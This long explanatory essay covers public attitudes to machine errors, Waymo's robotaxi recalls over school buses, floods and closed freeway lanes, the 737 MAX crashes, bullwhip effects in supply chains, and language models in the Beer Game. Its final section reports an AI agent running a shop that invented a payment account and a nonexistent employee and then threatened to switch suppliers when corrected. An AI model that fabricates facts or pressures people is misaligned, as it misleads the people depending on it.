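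Slovic did not ask about driverless vehicles, but a driverless truck would probably score fairly high on both dread and unfamiliarity. A motorist next to any truck, with or without a driver, has no control over it, could easily die in a collision with it, and gets little of the money the freight company saves. The missing driver therefore probably adds more to unfamiliarity than to dread. The technology is new, its safety record is short, and other road users cannot tell what the computer has detected. A driverless truck is still more familiar than a pesticide in one respect, because a crash causes immediate, visible harm.

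An AI agent that books freight is also new, but few people would dread it, because the obvious failure is a late parcel. People could therefore underestimate the risk when the shipment is medicine or dangerous goods.

### How one failure affects trust in other systems

Slovic also argued that people's reaction to an accident depends partly on what it seems to reveal about the future. A train crash can kill many people without causing much public alarm, because people think they understand railways. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it severely damaged the nuclear industry because people took it as a sign that worse could follow.

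Longoni, Cian and Kyung found a similar effect with government software in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023). In 13 studies, the researchers told 3,724 participants about a failure by either an algorithm or a government employee, in work such as allocating benefits. They then asked about a different algorithm or employee doing the same kind of work. Participants generalised more from the algorithm's failure than from the employee's. They thought algorithms were more alike than people are, so they took one algorithm's mistake as stronger evidence about the others.

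If people think about vehicles in the same way, a crash by one company's robotaxi should damage trust in its competitors. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa et al., 2021) found that Twitter posts about self-driving vehicles became more negative after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars in March 2018. But people who post about a crash are not typical of the public, and their anger may not last.

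AAA's surveys showed no rise in fear after the Cruise accident, although a yearly survey could miss a loss of trust that lasted a few weeks. Regulators can distinguish between companies even when the public does not. For example, California suspended Cruise's permits after the accident but let Waymo continue.

### How safe people want machines to be

Most people want driverless cars to be considerably safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some respondents judged driverless vehicles and others judged vehicles with human drivers, so the researchers could compare the risk levels at which the same share of people would accept each kind.

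In one survey, people would tolerate driverless vehicles as readily as human-driven ones only if the driverless vehicles were four to five times as safe. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about one hundredth of the current level on the roads. The answer to "how safe is safe enough?" therefore depends a lot on whether people are asked what they would tolerate or what they would be happy with.

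In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan used three studies with more than 4,500 participants to examine why people want self-driving cars to be safer than the average human driver. One reason was algorithm aversion. Another was that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is only as safe as the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

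Many of these people are overconfident, but their reasoning is partly right. A minority of drunk, reckless and exhausted drivers raise the average crash rate, so most drivers may well be safer than average. A careful, sober driver who switched to a self-driving car that was only as safe as the average driver would be at greater risk than before.

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed in 2025 expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. His main concern was AI-enabled catastrophe, such as the use of biological weapons, so the result is only indirect evidence of what people want from a self-driving truck or a warehouse robot.

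It is also unclear how safe a driverless car would have to be to meet aviation's standard, because the answer depends on whether risk is compared by trip or by distance. Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight. About 36,000 people die on American roads each year in somewhat more than three trillion miles of driving, or about one death per 90 million miles. A ten-mile drive therefore carries about a one in nine million chance of a death, and a driverless car would need to be a little over three times as safe to match a flight. Compared by distance with a 1,000-mile flight, the car would need to be more than 300 times as safe. These figures are rough, partly because the road deaths include people outside the vehicle.

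Science Focus' *Majority of public believe 'AI should not make any mistakes'* reports a poll by the AI company Fountech.ai in which 61% agreed with the statement in the title and 45% said a machine's errors would be harder to forgive than a person's. The article gives no sample size, so the percentages are weak evidence.

Survey respondents can also demand perfection without giving anything up. People accept more risk when a service is useful to them, and Waymo's passengers rode without proof that the cars were a hundred times safer. But other road users, unlike these passengers, had no choice about being exposed to the risk.

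### Whom people blame

People do not always blame the machine most. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car. One drove and the other could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

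In serious accidents with driver assistance, the automation and the driver have usually both made a mistake. For example, the automation fails to brake for a pedestrian, and the driver, who should have been watching, does not brake either. Awad and colleagues warned that the public might pay too little attention to faults in the automation, and that juries might therefore do too little to make carmakers fix them.

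The result is compatible with Dietvorst's because trust and blame are different judgements. Dietvorst's participants decided whom to rely on in future, while Awad's decided who was responsible for something that had already happened. A person who thinks driver assistance is unreliable may blame the driver more for failing to watch it.

When no human shares control, people seem to judge a machine more harshly than they would a human. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), found that people blamed both human drivers and automated vehicles less for mistakes in difficult situations, but blamed the automated vehicles more overall. De Freitas and colleagues, in *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (2025), found that when another vehicle was at fault in an accident, participants were more likely to think about how a driverless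 car could have avoided it than how a human-driven car could have, and they held the driverless car's maker more liable.

In *Machines versus humans* (2019), Liu, Du and Xu described crashes to 1,267 participants and changed only whether a human or a computer was driving. Participants rated the crash itself as more severe when a computer was driving, whether the victim was injured or killed and whether or not the vehicle caused the crash. The researchers attributed this to negative feelings that participants already had about self-driving vehicles.

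All of these studies used written stories, and no participant decided a real case. A jury would hear days of evidence about what the car's sensors detected, which might reduce or increase the difference.

### Whether the harsher judgement is reasonable

Judging machines more harshly than people is a bias only if similar errors by each deserve the same response. The argument for treating them differently has three premises.

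One premise is that one machine's error shows how every copy will behave. A human driver who misreads a row of cones and enters a closed lane is weak evidence about other drivers. But if a driverless car makes that mistake, every car running the same software would probably make it in the same situation, so people have good reason to think less of the whole fleet.

The best objection is that an uneventful trip is also evidence about every copy, and that a company can correct its entire fleet with one software update, whereas each human driver has to learn about unusual cones separately. The premise therefore justifies caution until the company has found the cause of the error and shown that its correction works. It gives less reason to distrust a competitor whose cars run different software, although companies that use similar methods may have similar weaknesses.

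Supporters of the harsher standard also argue that nobody can hold a machine to account. A truck driver who kills someone through carelessness may go to prison and has to live with what happened. Fear of this gives drivers a reason to be careful, and a trial gives the victim's family an explanation. A computer has no such fear and cannot apologise. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn make this problem worse, because their makers cannot fully predict what the machines will do, and blaming the makers may therefore seem unfair.

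A company can still be held responsible for harm its machine causes, and it can usually pay more compensation than a driver. Most people already seem to think this way. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, cite research in which people overwhelmingly blamed developers or users for harm done by algorithms. Responsibility is clearer when one company builds and operates the vehicle than when a software developer, a truck maker and a freight company can each blame the others. Even then, the lack of a clear culprit makes a crash more likely only if it makes the companies less careful.

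The remaining premise is that the person at risk did not choose the risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those others impose on them. A cyclist in the lane next to a robotaxi, unlike its passenger, has not chosen the risk.

The cyclist did not choose to share the road with drunk drivers either. If driverless cars crash less often, replacing human drivers with them reduces the risk that others impose on the cyclist. A supporter of the premise could answer with the legal scholar George Fletcher's argument, in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), that people may fairly expose each other to similar risks. Two motorists endanger each other about equally, but a computer that endangers a motorist is in no danger itself. This answer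 is more convincing for cars than for trucks, because freight companies already profit from trucks that endanger everyone around them far more than they endanger the driver.

None of these arguments justifies the choices in Dietvorst's admissions task. The participants knew the model's record, nobody could get hurt, and the only effect of rejecting the model was a smaller bonus. Rating a crash as more severe because a computer was driving is also hard to defend, since the victim's injuries are the same.

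Wanting machines to be safer than people by some margin is easier to defend, especially while a system's record is short and its makers are still finding shared faults. But if the margin is large, people will continue to die in ordinary crashes while a system that is already somewhat safer stays off the road. Waiting is reasonable when there is little evidence that the system is safer, and becomes harder to justify as the evidence grows.

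## Errors in situations the system does not recognise

Londoners worried most about how driverless taxis would respond to unexpected situations, and some of the best-documented robotaxi errors happened in such situations. Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children, continued into floodwater and entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed. In its reports to the federal regulator, Waymo attributes these errors to the software's decisions and mentions no broken equipment.

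### How a car gets from sensor data to a path

Most driving systems that use machine learning work in stages, although newer designs combine some of them. The computer receives a camera image as a grid of colour values and a lidar scan as a set of points with distances. Neural networks turn this data into a list of objects, each with a position, a size, a speed and a score for every label the network has learned, such as 0.9 for "cone" and 0.05 for "pedestrian". Tracking software matches the objects from one moment to the next to measure how they are moving, and places them on a stored map of lanes and signs.

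Another network predicts what each moving object will do. It might give a van at a junction a 70% chance of going straight on and a 30% chance of turning right. The planner then generates many possible paths for the car and compares them. In a simplified form, it adds up the bad outcomes that each path could have:

cost of a path = sum of (probability of each outcome × penalty for that outcome)

The penalty is very large for hitting someone, smaller for blocking another vehicle, and smaller still for braking sharply. The car follows the path with the lowest total penalty until the next pass through the control loop.

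Each stage works from the previous stage's summary of the scene, so an early error can make every later calculation wrong. In Tempe in 2018, the sensors on an Uber test car detected Elaine Herzberg pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before the car hit and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software kept changing her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

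The software can also make an error in an unusual scene even when it labels everything correctly. It may correctly identify water on the road, but the label "water" does not indicate how deep it is. It may also recognise a situation and apply the right rule, then wrongly calculate that the rule no longer applies. For example, a self-driving car may stop correctly for a school bus and then drive off for no reason apparent to a bystander.

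### Why rare situations are common in total

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. At that rate, a situation that arises once in a million rides occurs about every two weeks. If there are 1,000 different situations that rare, they occur about 500 times a week in total.

Experience removes these surprises slowly. The chance that a particular one-in-a-million situation has not come up after N rides is about e^(−N/1,000,000). After a million rides this is 37%, so about 370 of the 1,000 situations would still be new to the company. After three million rides, about 50 would be. Real situations also differ in how rare they are. The more frequent ones tend to appear first, so the rest take longer and longer to find.

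In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. For example, if engineers reviewed a million rides and found 200 situations that had each happened only once, they should expect something new in about one ride in 5,000. For a fleet of Waymo's size, that would be 100 new situations a week.

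In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), the engineer Philip Koopman argued that developers may not be able to make a car safe enough by fixing its responses to unexpected situations one at a time. If there are thousands of these situations and each is very rare, fixing one hardly reduces how often the car meets a situation it can't handle.

Rarity only partly explains Waymo's errors. School buses stop in Austin every school day, and road crews regularly close freeway lanes. The situations were familiar, but details such as the position of the cones or the movement of traffic around the bus varied.

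### Stopped school buses

In most of the United States, drivers in both directions must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side, because children may be crossing. Drivers on the far side of a divided road are usually exempt. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, began investigating about 2,000 Waymo cars after one reportedly drove around the front of a bus as children got off, according to School Bus Fleet.

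Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the red lights were flashing.

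The simplified formula shows how such a change can affect a rule that nobody has edited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 20 for passing the bus and 50 for blocking it. If the software estimates a 10% chance that the car is blocking the bus, the expected penalty for staying is 5, so the car stays. If a new prediction method raises that estimate to 60%, the expected penalty for staying is 30, so the car passes the bus. Waymo's correction is consistent with this explanation, because it stopped the software from prioritising keeping out of the bus's way over waiting for it.

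Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in the number of buses its cars had passed. The company installed the correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Later that month, the Austin school district wrote to Waymo about 19 violations. The Robot Report says five of them happened after Waymo had told the district it had updated the software. In another case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

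The district asked Waymo not to operate while buses were picking up and dropping off students. On 24 November, an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), asked the company whether it had complied and whether it planned a recall. Eight days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and said that no car had hit anyone. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company believed the fix was sufficient and refused to suspend service around schools.

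The violations continued, and Austin had documented 23 by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January (Education Week, 2026). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a later violation that had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on East Oltorf Street. Its software sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car from an office: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

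A person gave the wrong answer, but the design allowed that one answer to send the car past the bus. Waymo's November correction dealt with cars that moved off to avoid blocking someone, so it would not have prevented this.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether a recall had solved the problem. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency said most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

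If Waymo is right about the citations, its cars probably pass buses much less often now. The 12 citations in its filing came within about seven weeks. At that pace, Waymo would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. But citations are an incomplete count because they depend on bus cameras and on police following up the recordings. NHTSA could conclude that the 2025 correction was inadequate even if later changes worked.

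### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* places the flooding in San Antonio. The car's software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and did not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The perception stage had therefore largely worked, and the error was in how the car responded.

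Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The remedy did not change how a car responds to water, so it depends on predicting where water will collect. CBS News reports that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. In a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still being developed and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

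### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it kept track of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

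NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. In the second case, a car could enter a closed lane while trying to avoid something else. Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo with his fiancée when it drove through a construction zone that month, told CBS News that he saw construction signs and police lights ahead and that the car "sped up". He thought they would die. The police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

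Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone. According to the filing, cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

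The errors recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to overtake California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them. The car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

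Waymo changed its operating rules that day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that crews had coned off.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV pointed out that the November incidents happened after Waymo had made corrections in response to incidents in May. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

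Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions and that its service on ordinary streets remained safe. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, according to recall documents cited by Rivers. The documents list 11 closed-lane incidents since 1 October, none of which caused a collision or injury. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

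A second recall filed on the same day did follow a collision. On 8 May a police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction appeared clear, the Waymo entered it and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. A human driver would normally understand that an officer's order to stop still applies when passing traffic blocks the view of the officer. Waymo began issuing a correction in September and finished on 6 November.

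### Why a software fix can leave the problem in place

Errors that look the same to the public, such as passing a school bus, may have several unrelated causes. Engineers can completely remove the cause they have found and leave the others. In two such cases in Austin, one car moved off because of a faulty calculation about blocking traffic, and another because a remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

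Such errors are harder to correct in learned software. If engineers train a network on recordings of the seven cars that drove between cones in May, it should do better with similar rows of cones. But it may have learned only the spacing of the cones on that stretch of road, for example, and not what a closed lane is. Replaying the old incidents will not show which it has learned, because the network will pass those tests either way.

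Making the car more cautious about cones also carries a risk, because stopping on a freeway is dangerous too. Suppose a car passes 10,000 groups of cones, of which 10 close its lane and the rest stand harmlessly on the shoulder. A detector that recognises 99% of the closures and wrongly reacts to 1% of the harmless groups would respond correctly about 10 times and brake needlessly about 100 times. If engineers raise the detector's threshold to prevent needless braking, the car will miss more closures.

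Any change can also introduce an error. The school bus fault appeared because Waymo had updated its prediction software, presumably to improve it. The feature responsible had been in the cars before the update, apparently without causing this fault. A company therefore has to retest behaviour it did not intend to change, including in situations it has never recorded.

It can also take a long time to learn whether a correction has worked. The 13 incidents in the June filing happened on only three dates, and the cars seem to have repeated the same mistake at the same closures. This supports the argument that one car's error is evidence about every car with the same software. It also means that engineers had far fewer than 13 separate situations to learn from. A few weeks without an incident after an update may mean only that no car has met a difficult closure.

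The repeated errors have one advantage for Waymo, which can direct the rest of the fleet away if the first car to enter a closed lane reports it immediately. This would reduce incidents even if the software still could not recognise the closure, but it would not protect the workers from the first car.

### Whether these errors show a lack of judgement

Some philosophers would say that these failures will continue because the software does not understand what it is doing. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that people can follow a rule only because they understand the situations in which it applies. A driver who knows the rule about school buses also knows that a police officer may wave traffic past a bus that has broken down. An engineer could add this as an exception, but it has its own exceptions, so the list never ends. Dreyfus thought people did not need such a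 list because their bodies, needs and life among other people let them see what matters in a situation.

Dreyfus was writing mainly about programs with written rules, but he extended his argument to learned software in the introduction to the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He argued that a neural network can generalise from its examples in ways that people would find senseless, unless it shares enough of their needs and experience. A network that learned the spacing of the cones instead of the meaning of a closed lane would be an example.

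Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a related distinction between "reckoning" and judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is calculation with representations, such as labels and probabilities. Judgement, in his sense, also requires a commitment to the world that the representations describe. Someone with judgement cares whether their picture of a situation is right and takes responsibility for acting on it. Smith thought that existing AI was very good at reckoning and had no judgement, but he did not rule out that a machine could one day have it.

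On this view, a person with judgement stops for a school bus because of the children, and the lights are only a sign that children may be there. Even if the person wonders whether they are blocking traffic, the children matter more. Waymo's software had no such concern to guide it when its calculation was wrong, and neither did the car that drove on after it lost sight of the police officer.

Human judgement does not prevent these errors either. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services estimates that vehicles illegally passed American school buses about 39 million times in the 2024–25 school year, down from about 45 million the year before. It bases its estimates on one-day counts by bus drivers. People also drown every year after driving into floodwater.

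The total for human drivers does not show whether Waymo's cars do better or worse than people, because researchers would also need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the December recall, so the company evidently did not think the comparison excused the fault.

A follower of Dreyfus or Smith could also answer that most people who pass a stopped school bus know what it means but are impatient or distracted, so fines and cameras can change their behaviour. A machine that lacks this understanding may fail again in a new way. This is a good reason to expect different errors from machines, but not necessarily more of them, since software never passes a bus out of impatience. A child crossing the road is in the same danger whichever kind of error occurs.

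Another reply is that machines may not need judgement to behave well. Dreyfus dismissed early chess programs, but one of them, Mac Hack, beat him in 1967. Thirty years later, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching enormous numbers of positions, which is not how people play. Machines could also drive well without judgement, although driving is less predictable than chess, which has fixed rules and nothing like a road crew to respond to.

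Supporters of this reply point to newer models trained on much broader data. In 2024 Waymo researchers presented EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. Gemini had been trained on huge amounts of text and images, most of it unrelated to driving. That training may have included descriptions of floods, roadworks and police officers, so a model like EMMA does not have to learn what they mean from driving examples alone. The researchers acknowledged that EMMA could process only a few images at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

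Broader training should leave fewer situations completely new to the software, and it weakens Dreyfus's argument that a network shares too little of people's experience. Results on the road have not yet shown that it is enough. The November recall for closed lanes covered Waymo's newer, sixth-generation system as well as its fifth. A better test would be to leave whole categories of situation, such as floods, out of the driving examples and see whether the car still responds sensibly. If the car did so about as reliably as people do, whether philosophers called this judgement would matter much less for safety.

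Until then, a car can partly make up for poor judgement by stopping when its software is uncertain. The car on East Oltorf Street stopped and asked for help, but the one in San Antonio drove on after detecting water that might be too deep.

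## Routine actions taken on wrong information

A control system can also cause harm in a familiar situation by taking an action it was built to take, but at the wrong time. If a thermostat's sensor is broken and always reads 10°C, the thermostat will keep heating the room until someone turns it off. Its rule is sensible and the heater works, but the sensor is its only source of information about the temperature. Running the control loop again doesn't help, because the sensor will give the same false reading.

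When a system takes a routine action on wrong information, the error looks careless because a person would notice that something was wrong. Someone sweating in front of a thermometer that reads 10°C concludes that the thermometer is broken. A machine can do the same only if it has a second source of information and its designers have programmed or trained it to compare the two.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

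The best-known example is two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. The aircraft has a vane on each side of its nose that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If the angle is too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at high angles, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS used only one vane at a time, and when that vane measured too high an angle, the system tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

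*Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigators (KNKT), traces the first crash to a faulty replacement vane on a Lion Air aircraft. The fault had already caused similar problems on the previous flight. That crew landed safely in Jakarta, but their written report of the defect was incomplete. According to the Aviation Safety Network, an engineer flushed parts of the airspeed and altitude equipment and cleaned an electrical connector, and the airline put the aircraft back into service with the faulty vane.

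When the aircraft took off again on 29 October 2018, the left vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and continued to do so until the recording ended. The captain's control column began to shake, the standard stall warning, but the co-pilot's did not. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS could activate, and it pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots, whom Boeing had not told about MCAS, used the switches on their control columns to bring the nose back up. Each time they did this, MCAS reset, and a few seconds later it responded to the same false angle by pushing the nose down again. Fortune (2018) reported that the trim system, which tilts the stabiliser, moved more than 30 times during the flight. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

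On 10 March 2019, the left vane on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed immediately after take-off. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes four nose-down commands from MCAS, all triggered by the false reading. The crew switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll of the two crashes to 346.

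Ethiopia's report on the second accident attributed the false reading to an electrical fault, while the NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the vane. The NTSB also wanted the report to list the crew's handling of the trim and engine power as a cause, according to AIN (2022). In both accounts, MCAS acted on one false reading while the vane on the other side of the nose gave a different one.

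Boeing announced a correction under which MCAS would operate only if both vanes agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than pilots could overcome with the control column. When two vanes disagree, a computer can tell that one must be wrong but not which, so the safe response is to leave MCAS off. An aircraft with three vanes can use the two that agree.

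MCAS was a fixed control law written by engineers, not AI, so the crashes are no evidence of how often AI systems make mistakes. They do show that a controller can kill people while its software runs exactly as written. AI carries the same danger, because a neural network calculates its output from whatever numbers it receives. A learned controller might have done better than MCAS, because training on many flights could teach it that two vanes rarely differ by 20 degrees. But it might also have learned to rely on a single vane, and that weakness is harder to find in a network than in a written rule.

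The final report by the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020) placed most of the blame on people. It criticised Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its managers for a lack of transparency, and the Federal Aviation Administration for "grossly insufficient oversight".

### How a false number spreads through a supply chain

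In logistics the same kind of error usually costs money rather than lives, but it can spread from one company to the next. Consider a hypothetical shop whose ordering software keeps a target amount of stock, counting both the units on the shelf and those already on order:

target stock = daily demand × (lead time + 1)

The lead time is the number of days a delivery takes. If the shop sells 100 units a day and deliveries take 10 days, the target is 100 × 11 = 1,100 units. Each evening the software orders the 100 units sold that day, which brings the total back to the target.

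One evening, a fault sends every sales record to the software twice. Measured demand doubles to 200 units and the target rises to 2,200. The software orders 1,200 units, of which 100 replace the day's real sales and 1,100 are surplus. Its formula and arithmetic are correct. A stock clerk would probably ask how the shop could have sold 200 units when only 100 had left the shelves, but the software makes that check only if someone has programmed it to.

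The supplier then receives an order for 1,200 units instead of 100, and its records are accurate because the shop did order that many. Suppose the supplier uses the same formula but bases demand on its average daily orders over the past 10 days. The average rises from 100 to 210, and the target from 1,100 to 2,310. The supplier orders 2,410 units from the manufacturer, 1,200 to replace what it owes the shop and 1,210 to reach its new target. If the manufacturer orders parts by the same method, it orders 4,951 sets. The surplus grows by a factor of 2.1 (1 + 11/10) at each stage, from 1,100 to 2,310 to 4,851.

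Repairing the feed disrupts orders again. The shop's target falls back to 1,100 units. The shop already has 2,200 on the shelf or on order, so it orders nothing for 11 days. The supplier sees demand disappear and may cut its own orders too far.

The American retailer Target expanded into Canada in 2013. *The Last Days of Target* (2016), by the journalist Joe Castaldo, describes how hurried employees entered product details incorrectly, for instance by giving dimensions in inches instead of centimetres. Only about 30% of the data in the system was correct, compared with 98% or 99% in Target's American system. The software went on planning stock with the false figures, and warehouses overflowed while shelves stood empty. Target left Canada in 2015, though the data was not the only reason for the failure.

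### Language models in a simulated supply chain

Orders tend to swing more widely the further a company is from the final customer, even when nobody's data is wrong. Researchers call this the bullwhip effect. Management students have learned about it since the 1960s from the Beer Game, in which four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next company up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries take about two weeks. Players pay for unsold stock and for orders they cannot fill. Many forget about beer that is already on its way and order it again.

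In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Older models had about twice the students' costs. Newer models did better than the students, and the best combination of model, shared information and spending limits cut costs by up to 80%.

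The averages hide large differences between games. The researchers ran each model 30 times with identical customer demand and identical instructions.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 |

GPT-5 mini's average cost was 33% below the students', but in its worst game it did considerably worse than the average student team. A company that judged it by average cost would miss this risk.

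To find out where the differences came from, Long and colleagues kept customer demand at four units every week. Orders still varied from game to game, slightly for the retailer and more for companies further up the chain, and the variation tended to grow as the weeks passed. One model's strange order became misleading information for the next, as in the example of the shop and its supplier, even though no model had received false data about customers.

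A common way to make language models more consistent is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for each order, and it did not help. They concluded that the models had no stable method for managing stock, so additional answers repeated the same faults, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or ignoring deliveries already on the way. Training one model on simulated games, with feedback about costs, worked much better, as the last row of the table shows. A simple spending limit also prevented some panic buying and cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%.

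*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an experiment with human players by Croson and Donohue, in which letting every company see the others' stock reduced the bullwhip effect but did not end it. Long and colleagues found that all their models did better when they were given current customer demand. But the more advanced models did worse with five weeks of history and an analysis than with the current figure alone, apparently because the extra material distracted them.

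The Beer Game is much simpler than a real freight network, and its products never spoil or go to the wrong city. The models in the study were also small or are no longer among the most capable. When four of them play together, it is hard to tell which one caused a problem. *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a set of business tests for language models, avoids this last difficulty by having one model play the retailer while fixed formulas run the other three companies.

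### Agents in charge of real shops

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, provided the physical labour. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude chose products, set prices, dealt with customers and decided when to restock, and the shop lost money.

Some of the agent's errors were routine actions based on information it had invented. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also referred to a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and when a real employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist, it threatened to find another restocking service. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements. Because an agent bases its next step partly on what it has already written, it can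 go on to treat an invention as fact.

In other cases, the correct information was available but the agent didn't look for it. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, also enjoyed talking it into discounts, so the shop's total loss was partly the result of manipulation and not only of careless error.

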